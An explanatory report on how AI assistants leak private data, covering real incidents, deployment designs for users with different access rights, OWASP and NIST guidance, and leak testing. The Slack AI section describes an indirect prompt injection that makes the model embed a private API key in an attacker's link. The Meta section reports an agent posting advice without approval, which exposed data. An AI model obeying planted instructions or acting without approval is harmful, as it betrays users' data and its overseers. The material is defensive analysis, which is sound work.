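Most of the evidence about these leaks comes from experiments and demonstrations, in which researchers chose both the assistant and the attack. Incidents at real companies give some idea of which causes matter in practice. One way to sort them is to ask whether the data would still have reached the wrong person if an ordinary search program had held the same credentials as the assistant and served the same people. This test was devised for this comparison, so nobody has checked how well it works.

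A search program here means ordinary code that finds stored text and displays it unchanged. It can have bugs and far more access than it needs, but it doesn't follow instructions in the text, rewrite anything or give advice. If such a program would have exposed the same data, the leak didn't depend on the model, and the ordinary view explains it. If not, the leak depended on something the model did, though not necessarily on a failure to keep a secret.

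The test concerns only causes. A search program would have shown employees the same overshared HR files that Copilot did, so the answer in that case is yes, even though Copilot probably made the files much easier to find. The test also can't produce a rate, because published incidents are only the ones that somebody noticed and made public, not a random sample.

### Chat logs in open storage

The relay company 302.ai sells access to many developers' models through one service. In August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone on the internet could open one of its file storage containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, the container held 17.6 million files. Images, video and audio took up nearly all the space, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the models'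 replies. Some logs included birth dates and home addresses. Others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, so the people exposed probably included customers who had never heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews found the bucket on 2 August, told 302.ai on 11 August and noticed on 8 September that it was no longer open. The files were exposed for at least nine days, and perhaps much longer. The bucket lacked the most basic check, a login, and the repair was to close it. 302.ai had not commented when Cybernews published its report, and Cybernews had no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded the files.

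Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stores the conversations itself. Fox News reports that a security researcher who goes by Harry could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app kept them in a database on Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, and an incorrect setting made it easy for outsiders to get authenticated access. The database apparently accepted outsiders as valid users without limiting them to their own messages, which is a failure of authorisation.

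Harry examined a sample of about 60,000 users and more than a million messages, so the full total relies on what he reported. Codeway, the app's publisher, did not respond to Fox News. The Fox News report does not give dates for the exposure or describe a fix.

The answer to the test is clearly yes in both cases, because an outsider didn't need the assistant and the same settings would have exposed holiday photographs or invoices. The two incidents are therefore nearly useless for judging whether a model can keep data private. They do matter to an owner like Dana, because her assistant's logs contain its replies to her. If it quotes the payroll file to her, the log will also contain the salaries, and the original file's access control list doesn't protect that copy.

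### Another customer's projects

Asana, which sells project-management software, had a fault closer to the one in Dana's assistant. On 1 May 2025 it launched a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting assistants to outside tools and data, so that customers could ask ChatGPT or Copilot about their Asana projects. A bug in the server could show one company's data to users at another.

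According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), the exposed data could include projects, teams and tasks, limited to what each user's own permissions covered. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected. The exposure could have lasted up to 34 days before Asana found the bug on 4 June. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone had looked at another company's data.

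Asana took the server down, corrected the code and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. In the status updates copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the shutdown as maintenance from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June. In a later quarterly report to investors, Asana confirmed that a flaw in its MCP feature may have made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature.

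The public accounts describe the failed check only in general terms. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), editor Lee Neely blamed incomplete enforcement of access control. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a shared server can mix up customers' data, such as answering one customer from a cache filled for another or running a process that keeps data from the previous request.

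The catalogue also mentions software that reuses one model's context for several users, which would make the model part of the problem. That is unlikely here, because the models belonged to products such as ChatGPT and the bug was in Asana's server. Asana's current instructions require users to log in and let them connect with any compatible program their administrator hasn't blocked. They don't require the program to contain a language model. A search program that sent the same request would very probably have received the same data.

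### Copilot and the confidential drafts

A mistake in ordinary code also caused Microsoft's Copilot fault of early 2026, which let the assistant process emails that a company's policy should have kept from it. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, Copilot Chat could summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders.

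Microsoft told Fox News that the user had written the affected emails. Copilot could therefore summarize Dana's confidential draft for her, but not for Eli. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads in those folders, including messages from other people. Dana could normally read those messages too.

It is uncertain how long the fault lasted. Computing reports that Microsoft detected it on 21 January, while Fox News reports that it began that day. In early February, Microsoft started deploying a fix, which CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* describes as a configuration update. Copilot therefore ignored the labels for at least around two weeks.

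No unauthorised person is known to have seen anything, so the test can't be applied to a person. But a company that sets such a policy may well regard Copilot itself as the forbidden reader. In that case the answer is yes, because the policy could fail without the model misjudging anything. A search program under the same policy, with the same error in its code, would have opened the same emails.

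### A link that carried the key

Slack AI is different because the software checked permissions correctly and private data could still get out. It answers questions by searching messages in the workplace chat service Slack, including public messages and private ones the user can already access (Willison, 2024, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*). PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* explains how an attacker could exploit Slack AI.

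In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer keeps an API key (a password that programs use to identify themselves) in a private channel that nobody else can read. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts an instruction there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds the private note and, because every workspace member may read public channels, the attacker's post. Both go into the model's context.

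The model then follows the attacker's instruction and replies with a fake error message and a link to log in again, with the key included in the link's address. If the developer clicks, the key goes to the attacker's server. The developer would have trouble finding the cause, because the answer cites only the private channel and the attacker's post doesn't appear on the first page of search results.

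An ordinary search program would have shown the developer the key and, further down, a strange post from a colleague. The attacker could still have put a link in that post, but the link couldn't have contained a key the attacker had never seen. The attack needed the model to copy the key into the link, so the answer to the test is no. The answer is the same for EchoLeak, for much the same reason, though there the victim didn't have to click a link.

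Slack's first response shows how easily a permission check can seem like enough. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and explained that members are supposed to be able to search public channels. That was true, but the complaint was about where the private key went. The software did not effectively check whether an answer could carry private data to an outside address.

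PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack patched the flaw the same day. The flaw had been open for six days since PromptArmor reported it to Slack, and for an unknown time before that. Slack (2024) did not explain how the patch works. It said the attack was possible only in "very limited and specific circumstances", by someone who already had an account in the workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

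An attacker may not have needed an account. On 14 August Slack AI had also started reading uploaded files, and PromptArmor thought it highly likely that hidden text in a PDF could carry the same instruction. The attacker would then only need an employee to upload the file. PromptArmor had not tried this because it tested Slack AI before the change.

PromptArmor also demonstrated a version in which the model contributed much less. A user asked for a summary of messages from a particular person, such as a manager, and the answer included the attacker's link to a fake login page. An ordinary search for that person's name could have turned up the same post and link. The model made the trick more convincing by presenting the link as part of its own answer, but it didn't need to add a secret to the link.

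### Bad advice at Meta

In 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, The Information reported, citing internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours Meta employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

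Meta classed this as a SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and has since resolved it. The public accounts don't specify what the employee changed, which data became accessible or how Meta reversed the change. Meta said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by making other checks. This is less dramatic than the headlines, which called the agent "rogue" and so suggested that it had opened the data itself. Meta has an obvious interest in Clayton's account, but the account fits the reported sequence of events. Clayton played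 down the fact that the agent should have shown its answer only to the person who asked for it, though The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether that person would have posted the answer anyway.

A search program would not have written or posted the advice, so the literal answer to the test is no. But the exposed data didn't pass through the agent's reply, so this was not a case of a model failing to keep a secret. The agent posted without approval, and an employee relying on that forum post was then able to open up restricted data. Bad advice from a colleague could have had the same result. The unapproved post does resemble the OpenClaw agents' posts in the wrong channel, and it would itself have been a leak if it had contained something private.

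### How much weight the count can bear

| Would a search program have exposed the data? | Incident | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 302.ai | Anyone could open the storage | The company has not commented |
| Yes | Chat & Ask AI | Outsiders could read the database | The scale depends on one researcher |
| Very probably | Asana | The server could return other customers' data | Public accounts don't explain the bug in detail |
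| Yes, if Copilot counts as the wrong reader | Microsoft Copilot | Faulty code ignored confidentiality labels | No unauthorised person is known to have seen anything |
| No | Slack AI | The model put a private key into an attacker's link | It was a demonstration, with no known theft |
| No, but the model leaked no secret | Meta | An employee followed an agent's bad advice | Meta has not described the change |

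Access-control and coding mistakes caused most of the incidents in the table, but that count depends on which cases are included. The table includes these six because their causes differ. Replacing the two storage errors with EchoLeak and the ChatGPT flaw that let one account reach another's email would raise the number of "no" answers from two to four.

The way incidents become public also affects the count. A researcher can find an open storage bucket by scanning the internet and prove the fault with a list of files. If Eli gets a salary figure out of Dana's assistant in a private chat, the only trace is a question and an answer in a log, and Eli has no reason to report it. Published cases therefore probably understate leaks through conversation. There is also some bias in the other direction, because security companies look for new kinds of attack and a story about a rogue agent gets more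 attention than one about a storage setting.

Larger samples also contain many ordinary mistakes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 24 publicly disclosed flaws in MCP software and found that 18 (75%) involved insufficient input checking, such as passing a client's text straight to a system command. That sample includes only flaws that people chose to disclose. *Exposed by Design* (2026) avoided that problem by testing 414 MCP servers reachable from the internet, and found at least one authentication weakness in 380. A weakness does not necessarily mean that data leaked, and some of those servers may have held nothing private.

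A public list of vulnerabilities can miss many of them. The researchers in the same audit reported 68 vulnerabilities, 49 of which were still confidential when they wrote the paper. Both studies looked for flaws in software, so neither can be used to estimate how often a model reveals a secret simply because someone asked.

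## Designing a deployment for people with different rights

Dana can't work out from published incidents how likely her assistant is to leak. But before she lets Eli and Fay write to it, she can decide how much would have to go wrong for either of them to see a closed document. If the assistant has no credential for the payroll file, Eli can't get the file from it, even if the model does everything he asks. But if the assistant can read the file and only a sentence in the prompt protects it, a single bad reply can expose what's in it.

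### From separate assistants to written rules

By that measure, the strongest design is a separate assistant, with separate credentials, for each trust boundary. Eli's copy logs in with an account that can open his 200 documents, and Fay's with one that can open her 30. Neither copy can leak the 790 documents that only Dana may open, however badly the model behaves, and a note saved in one copy can't appear in the other. One drawback is that somebody has to run three assistants and keep three sets of credentials correct. A larger one is that Eli's copy can't do work that crosses a boundary, such as checking his draft budget against the payroll file, even if Dana would have allowed a yes-or-no answer.

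Separation fails if the copies share infrastructure, as the ChatGPT containers shared a package service, or if somebody connects Eli's copy to Dana's account to save time. It also doesn't stop Fay from hiding instructions in an email to Dana, because Dana's own copy still reads Fay's email.

A simpler arrangement is one shared assistant whose account can open only the documents that everyone may read. For Dana, Eli and Fay, that means 20 documents. No check has to run when a question arrives, because the assistant can't open the other 980 for anyone. But Eli can't ask it about 180 other documents he is entitled to read, and Dana would probably want a private assistant as well. This arrangement tends to fail gradually as the group and the documents change. For example, someone who may open only 12 of the 20 documents joins the group, or Dana pastes a salary into a shared planning document,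 and nobody updates the account's access.

Retrieving documents under each user's rights restores most of what Eli lost. He can use all 200 of his documents and Fay all 30 of hers through the same assistant, and the intersection rule covers conversations between them. This is probably the best compromise for a large company, which could not run a separate assistant for every combination of readers. But the search service must hold all 1,000 documents, so a bug, an old index or a wrong access list can expose any of them, while the same bug in Eli's separate copy could expose only his 200.

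Some tasks need a closed document, such as the contract containing the date for Fay. Dana can approve these exceptions one at a time, while the assistant refuses everything she hasn't approved. Reviewing forty requests a day at half a minute each would take her 20 minutes, and by the fortieth she may not be reading them. A good request would show her the exact text, who will receive it and which closed documents were used to write it, though she could still miss a date encoded in the text.

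Requests for private data must be approved by the person whose data it is. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* reproduces advice from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, and includes sample code that runs a sensitive tool once "the user" has confirmed it. That works when the user owns the data. But Eli also uses Dana's assistant, and if he requests the payroll file and the confirmation prompt goes to him, he will approve his own request.

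Another sample in the cheat sheet contains a bug. It sorts actions into low, medium, high and critical risk, and by default it should automatically approve only the low-risk ones. But it compares the names of the levels as text, and "critical" and "high" both come before "low" in the alphabet. The code therefore approves a money transfer or an outgoing email automatically, but requires approval to write a file. A developer who tested it only on a medium-risk action would miss the bug, because the code handles that level correctly.

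Instructions and filters are the weakest protection. They can stop the assistant from carelessly revealing private data to a colleague who isn't trying to extract it, and a filter can catch most data with a fixed format, such as identity numbers. They can also make the assistant refuse people it should serve, as GPT-5.6-Sol often did in Muses-Bench. They fail when someone rewords a question, keeps asking or hides an instruction in a document.

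A written rule can contain the secret it is meant to protect. If the prompt tells the assistant not to mention the merger to Fay, anyone who extracts the prompt learns about the merger. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover the hidden parts of a context. Developers should therefore keep passwords and other secrets out of those parts, and never use them as the only control on who may access which data.

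### A private chat, a team channel and a public page

| Setting | Documents the assistant can use | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat with Eli | 200 | Search under Eli's rights |
| Private chat with Fay | 30 | Separate copy |
| Channel for Dana and Eli | 200 | Only documents open to both |
| Channel for all three | 20 | Only documents open to all |
| Public page | Published documents | Separate copy with no access to private files |

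In a private chat Eli logs in, so the assistant can search with his rights and use his account for other tools. Dana should give him an empty conversation and a separate memory, and remove private remarks from any profile that the software adds to every context. The same design would work for Fay, but Fay is a client with only 30 documents, so a separate copy takes little work and prevents a mistake in the company's search filter from exposing other documents to a client.

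A single channel for all three would limit the assistant to 20 documents. Two channels would serve them better, because the assistant could use 200 documents with Dana and Eli and 30 with Dana and Fay. The choice of documents should also allow for people who may join later and read the history. If Dana needs a closed document to answer a question in the channel, she can ask her private assistant and copy the part she wants to share into the channel. This is slower, but the channel's assistant never reads the document.

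A public page has no list of readers, so its assistant should use only documents that Dana would publish. Perhaps none of the 1,000 qualifies, since a document open to Dana, Eli and Fay isn't necessarily fit for strangers. The assistant needs its own store, and it should have no account on the private one and carry no memory from one visitor to the next. If visitors need something personal, such as an invoice, the page should make them log in, which turns the conversation into a private chat. This assistant has no private documents to reveal, though it can still give wrong answers or run up a large bill.

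Dana's own assistant is harder to protect, although nobody else can message it. It needs all 1,000 documents and reads email from anyone, so under the Rule of Two it should not send messages unsupervised. When replying to outsiders, it could draft from only the documents the recipient may open. A system that labels data, such as CaMeL, could let it use more documents and ask Dana about doubtful cases.

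### Dana and Eli on OpenClaw

OpenClaw's documentation puts identity first, scope next and model last. Dana first decides who can talk to the assistant, then where it may act and which tools it may use. Finally, she assumes that somebody will manipulate the model anyway and limits what that person could gain.

Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent with tools shares its authority, so one agent can't safely offer Eli 200 documents and Fay 30. Dana needs a gateway for herself, another for work with Eli, and a third if Fay is to have an assistant. For the one she shares with Eli, she could start from the strict configuration in OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide and add a few settings:

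| Step | Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `dmPolicy` | `pairing` | The assistant ignores strangers until Dana approves them |
| Identity | `groupPolicy` | `allowlist` | Only listed people can trigger the assistant in a group |
| Identity | `requireMention` | `true` | The assistant responds in a group only when someone mentions it |
| Scope | `session.dmScope` | `per-channel-peer` | Each person's direct messages have a separate history |
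| Scope | `contextVisibility` | `allowlist` | Quoted and earlier messages from unlisted people stay out of the context |
| Scope | `tools.sessions.visibility` | `self` | The agent can't search other people's conversations |
| Scope | `tools.exec.security` | `deny` | The agent can't run commands |
| Scope | `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` | `true` | File tools work only inside the agent's folder |

With pairing, a stranger who writes to the assistant receives a code that expires after an hour, and by default at most three requests can await approval on each channel. After approval, security depends on how reliably the software recognises the person. Display names are easy to copy, and OpenClaw lists matching people by name on Discord, Slack and other services among its dangerous options.

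Several defaults are looser than the table. Unless the owner changes `dmScope`, all direct messages share one session, including Dana's and Eli's. The command-line set-up writes the stricter value if nobody has chosen one. The default `contextVisibility` also allows quoted messages into the assistant's context from people who are not allowed to trigger it. OpenClaw's audit command can flag many risky settings, but it has no record of which documents Eli may read.

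The strict configuration also blocks the file tools, so the assistant has no documents to answer from. Dana can turn reading back on and copy the 200 documents she and Eli share into the agent's folder. She then has to update the copies whenever an original or its permissions change. The agent also needs its own accounts. If Dana signs it in to her mailbox, Eli may be able to access her mail through it, regardless of the entries in the table.

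The last thing to consider is the model. OpenClaw recommends the strongest current model for any agent with tools, and describes system-prompt rules as soft guidance. It also suggests using an agent without tools to summarise untrusted text for the main agent. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a planted instruction got through a similar handover in the three-agent test by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

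### Group chats with and without private memory

OpenAI took the simple approach of keeping personal memory out of ChatGPT group chats. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group and saved no new memories from one, according to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). This left out a great deal of private data. OpenAI's help pages list past chats, saved memories, files and connected email as possible sources of ChatGPT's personal context in other chats.

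In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT treated a group's creator like a stranger and asked for an option to load the creator's memory. The user argued that loading only one person's memory would prevent privacy problems. It might stop ChatGPT from confusing two people, but the rest of the group could then question an assistant that had the creator's private data, which is the same problem Dana had.

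The design also didn't protect anything already in the conversation. When someone added a person to an existing chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation, including any earlier private remarks, into a new group chat. Anyone in the group could share the invitation link, although everyone could see who had joined.

OpenAI has begun to withdraw the feature, and nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. In *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it is doing this to simplify the product and mentions no security problem, so the withdrawal isn't evidence against the design.

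Workplace products do the opposite, because an assistant that knows nothing about a company is of little use in its channels.

| Product | Private data the assistant can use in a group | What the owner has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group chats | What people put in the chat | Who has the link, and what the chat already contains |
| Claude Tag in Slack | Whatever the administrator's accounts can open | Which accounts each channel gets |
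| ChatGPT in Slack or Teams | Whatever the connected company account can open | That account's permissions |
| OpenClaw | Whatever the agent's tools and accounts can open | Who can message the agent, and what it can reach |

Dana, Eli and Fay could have used a ChatGPT group chat with almost no preparation, as long as they started a new one. With the other three products, a group's safety depends on decisions an owner or administrator makes beforehand.

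### Advice from OWASP and NIST

In its updated list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, OWASP (2026) still ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, rights or independence than its job needs, has risen to third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises companies to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

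Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that real incidents now count for a quarter of OWASP's ranking of LLM risks. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped off the list, but experts' votes kept it first. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to prevent such attacks. That is plausible, but victims also can't report attacks they don't notice, so the count is weak evidence that prompt injection has become rare.

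The most useful advice for Dana is to run tools with the rights of the person asking, so the agent can never do more than that person could. Retrieval under Eli's rights follows this rule, but it doesn't stop the agent from following instructions hidden in Fay's email. Citadelo also reports that OWASP now judges a disclosure by what the recipient can learn, whatever the text looks like. By that standard, "€7,000 a month" reveals Priya's salary as fully as the original figure does.

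OWASP's separate list for agents (2025) includes identity and privilege abuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* lists four remedies: short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a check on every action, and a separate identity for each agent. Dana's assistant might, for example, receive a credential that covers 30 documents and expires ten minutes after the assistant starts a reply to Fay. These remedies largely restate the older principles of least privilege and complete mediation.

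NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. One is OAuth, which lets a program use a token with limited rights instead of a person's password. Their draft mostly asks questions, several of which Dana also faces:

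- How can an owner set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do?
- How should an agent prove that it is acting on someone's behalf?
- When an agent combines data from several sources, how can the software tell whether the user may see the result?

Eli's two budget reports show why the last question is difficult, since he may read both but not the salary they reveal together.

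The proposed project would cover only part of Dana's problem, because Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval and leave public-facing agents for possible later work. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session listed for November, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the draft and describes the demonstration project as still planned. For now, Dana can apply the older identity standards, but she will have to decide how to search documents on behalf of several people without waiting for guidance from NIST.

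### Planted documents and test accounts

Dana can test her design by planting a file about an imaginary project, with an invented budget and a code name that appears nowhere else, such as Heron-4471. If the name turns up in a conversation with someone who isn't allowed to open the file, she has found a leak without risking real data. Her documents fall into four groups according to who may open them, so she needs at least one planted file for each group, each with its own code name. She also needs a test account for each person, with that person's rights, because her own account can open everything.

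| Who will read the reply | File open to all three | File for Dana and Eli | File for Dana and Fay | File for Dana only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Eli | answer | answer | withhold | withhold |
| Fay | answer | withhold | answer | withhold |
| Dana and Eli | answer | answer | withhold | withhold |
| Dana and Fay | answer | withhold | answer | withhold |
| Eli and Fay | answer | withhold | withhold | withhold |
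| All three | answer | withhold | withhold | withhold |

The assistant should answer in 14 of these 28 cases and withhold the information in the other 14. Dana should score the two halves separately, as Muses-Bench does, so that an assistant can't pass by refusing everything.

She should search both the model's context and its replies for the code names. A forbidden name in the context means the permission check has failed, even if the reply leaves it out. The assistant might also reveal the budget in other words, so she can have a second model read the conversation and try to work out the figure, as Huang and colleagues did in their negotiation tests.

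Planted facts should also go in the other places that hold private data, such as saved notes, old chats and the owner's profile. Testing an account that lost its access an hour ago can show whether the search index still has the old permissions.

Asking one question per case would miss many failures, because models often leak only after several rounds or repeated attempts. Dana's testers should reword their questions, claim to have her permission and keep going for at least ten rounds. They should test private chats and group chats separately, since GPT-5.2 leaked far more in private chats with an attacker. They should also send emails with hidden instructions from Fay's test account and check where the replies go.

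### What 300 clean tests can prove

A permission filter made of ordinary code normally gives the same result each time, so Dana learns more from testing new cases than from repeating old ones. A model's replies vary, so she has to estimate how often it leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance that n independent tests show no leak is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 300 tests show none. To find the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, she sets the chance of a clean run to 5%:

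(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The assistant could still leak in about 1% of conversations. When no test produces a leak, the highest plausible leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Independent tests with no leak | Highest leak rate still plausible | Average leaks in 1,000 conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

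Even 0.1% is a high rate for a busy assistant. The chance of at least one leak in 1,000 conversations would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A company that has 200 conversations a day with the assistant would reach 1,000 in five days. If the assistant has no credential for the payroll file, Dana doesn't need thousands of conversations to find out whether it will keep that file's contents secret.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Questions in the same conversation share a context, so she may learn little more from 300 questions spread over 30 conversations than from 30 separate tests. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of question she tried. Fay can choose whichever attack works best, so her success rate may be much higher than the average.

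If one of the 300 tests shows a leak, the highest plausible leak rate rises to about 1.6%. Dana might then change the prompt and rerun the same tests, but a clean result would mean less because she would have adjusted the prompt to pass them. She needs new questions whenever she changes the model or edits the prompt, since even an unrelated edit can undo a secrecy rule, as Shen and colleagues found with custom GPTs.
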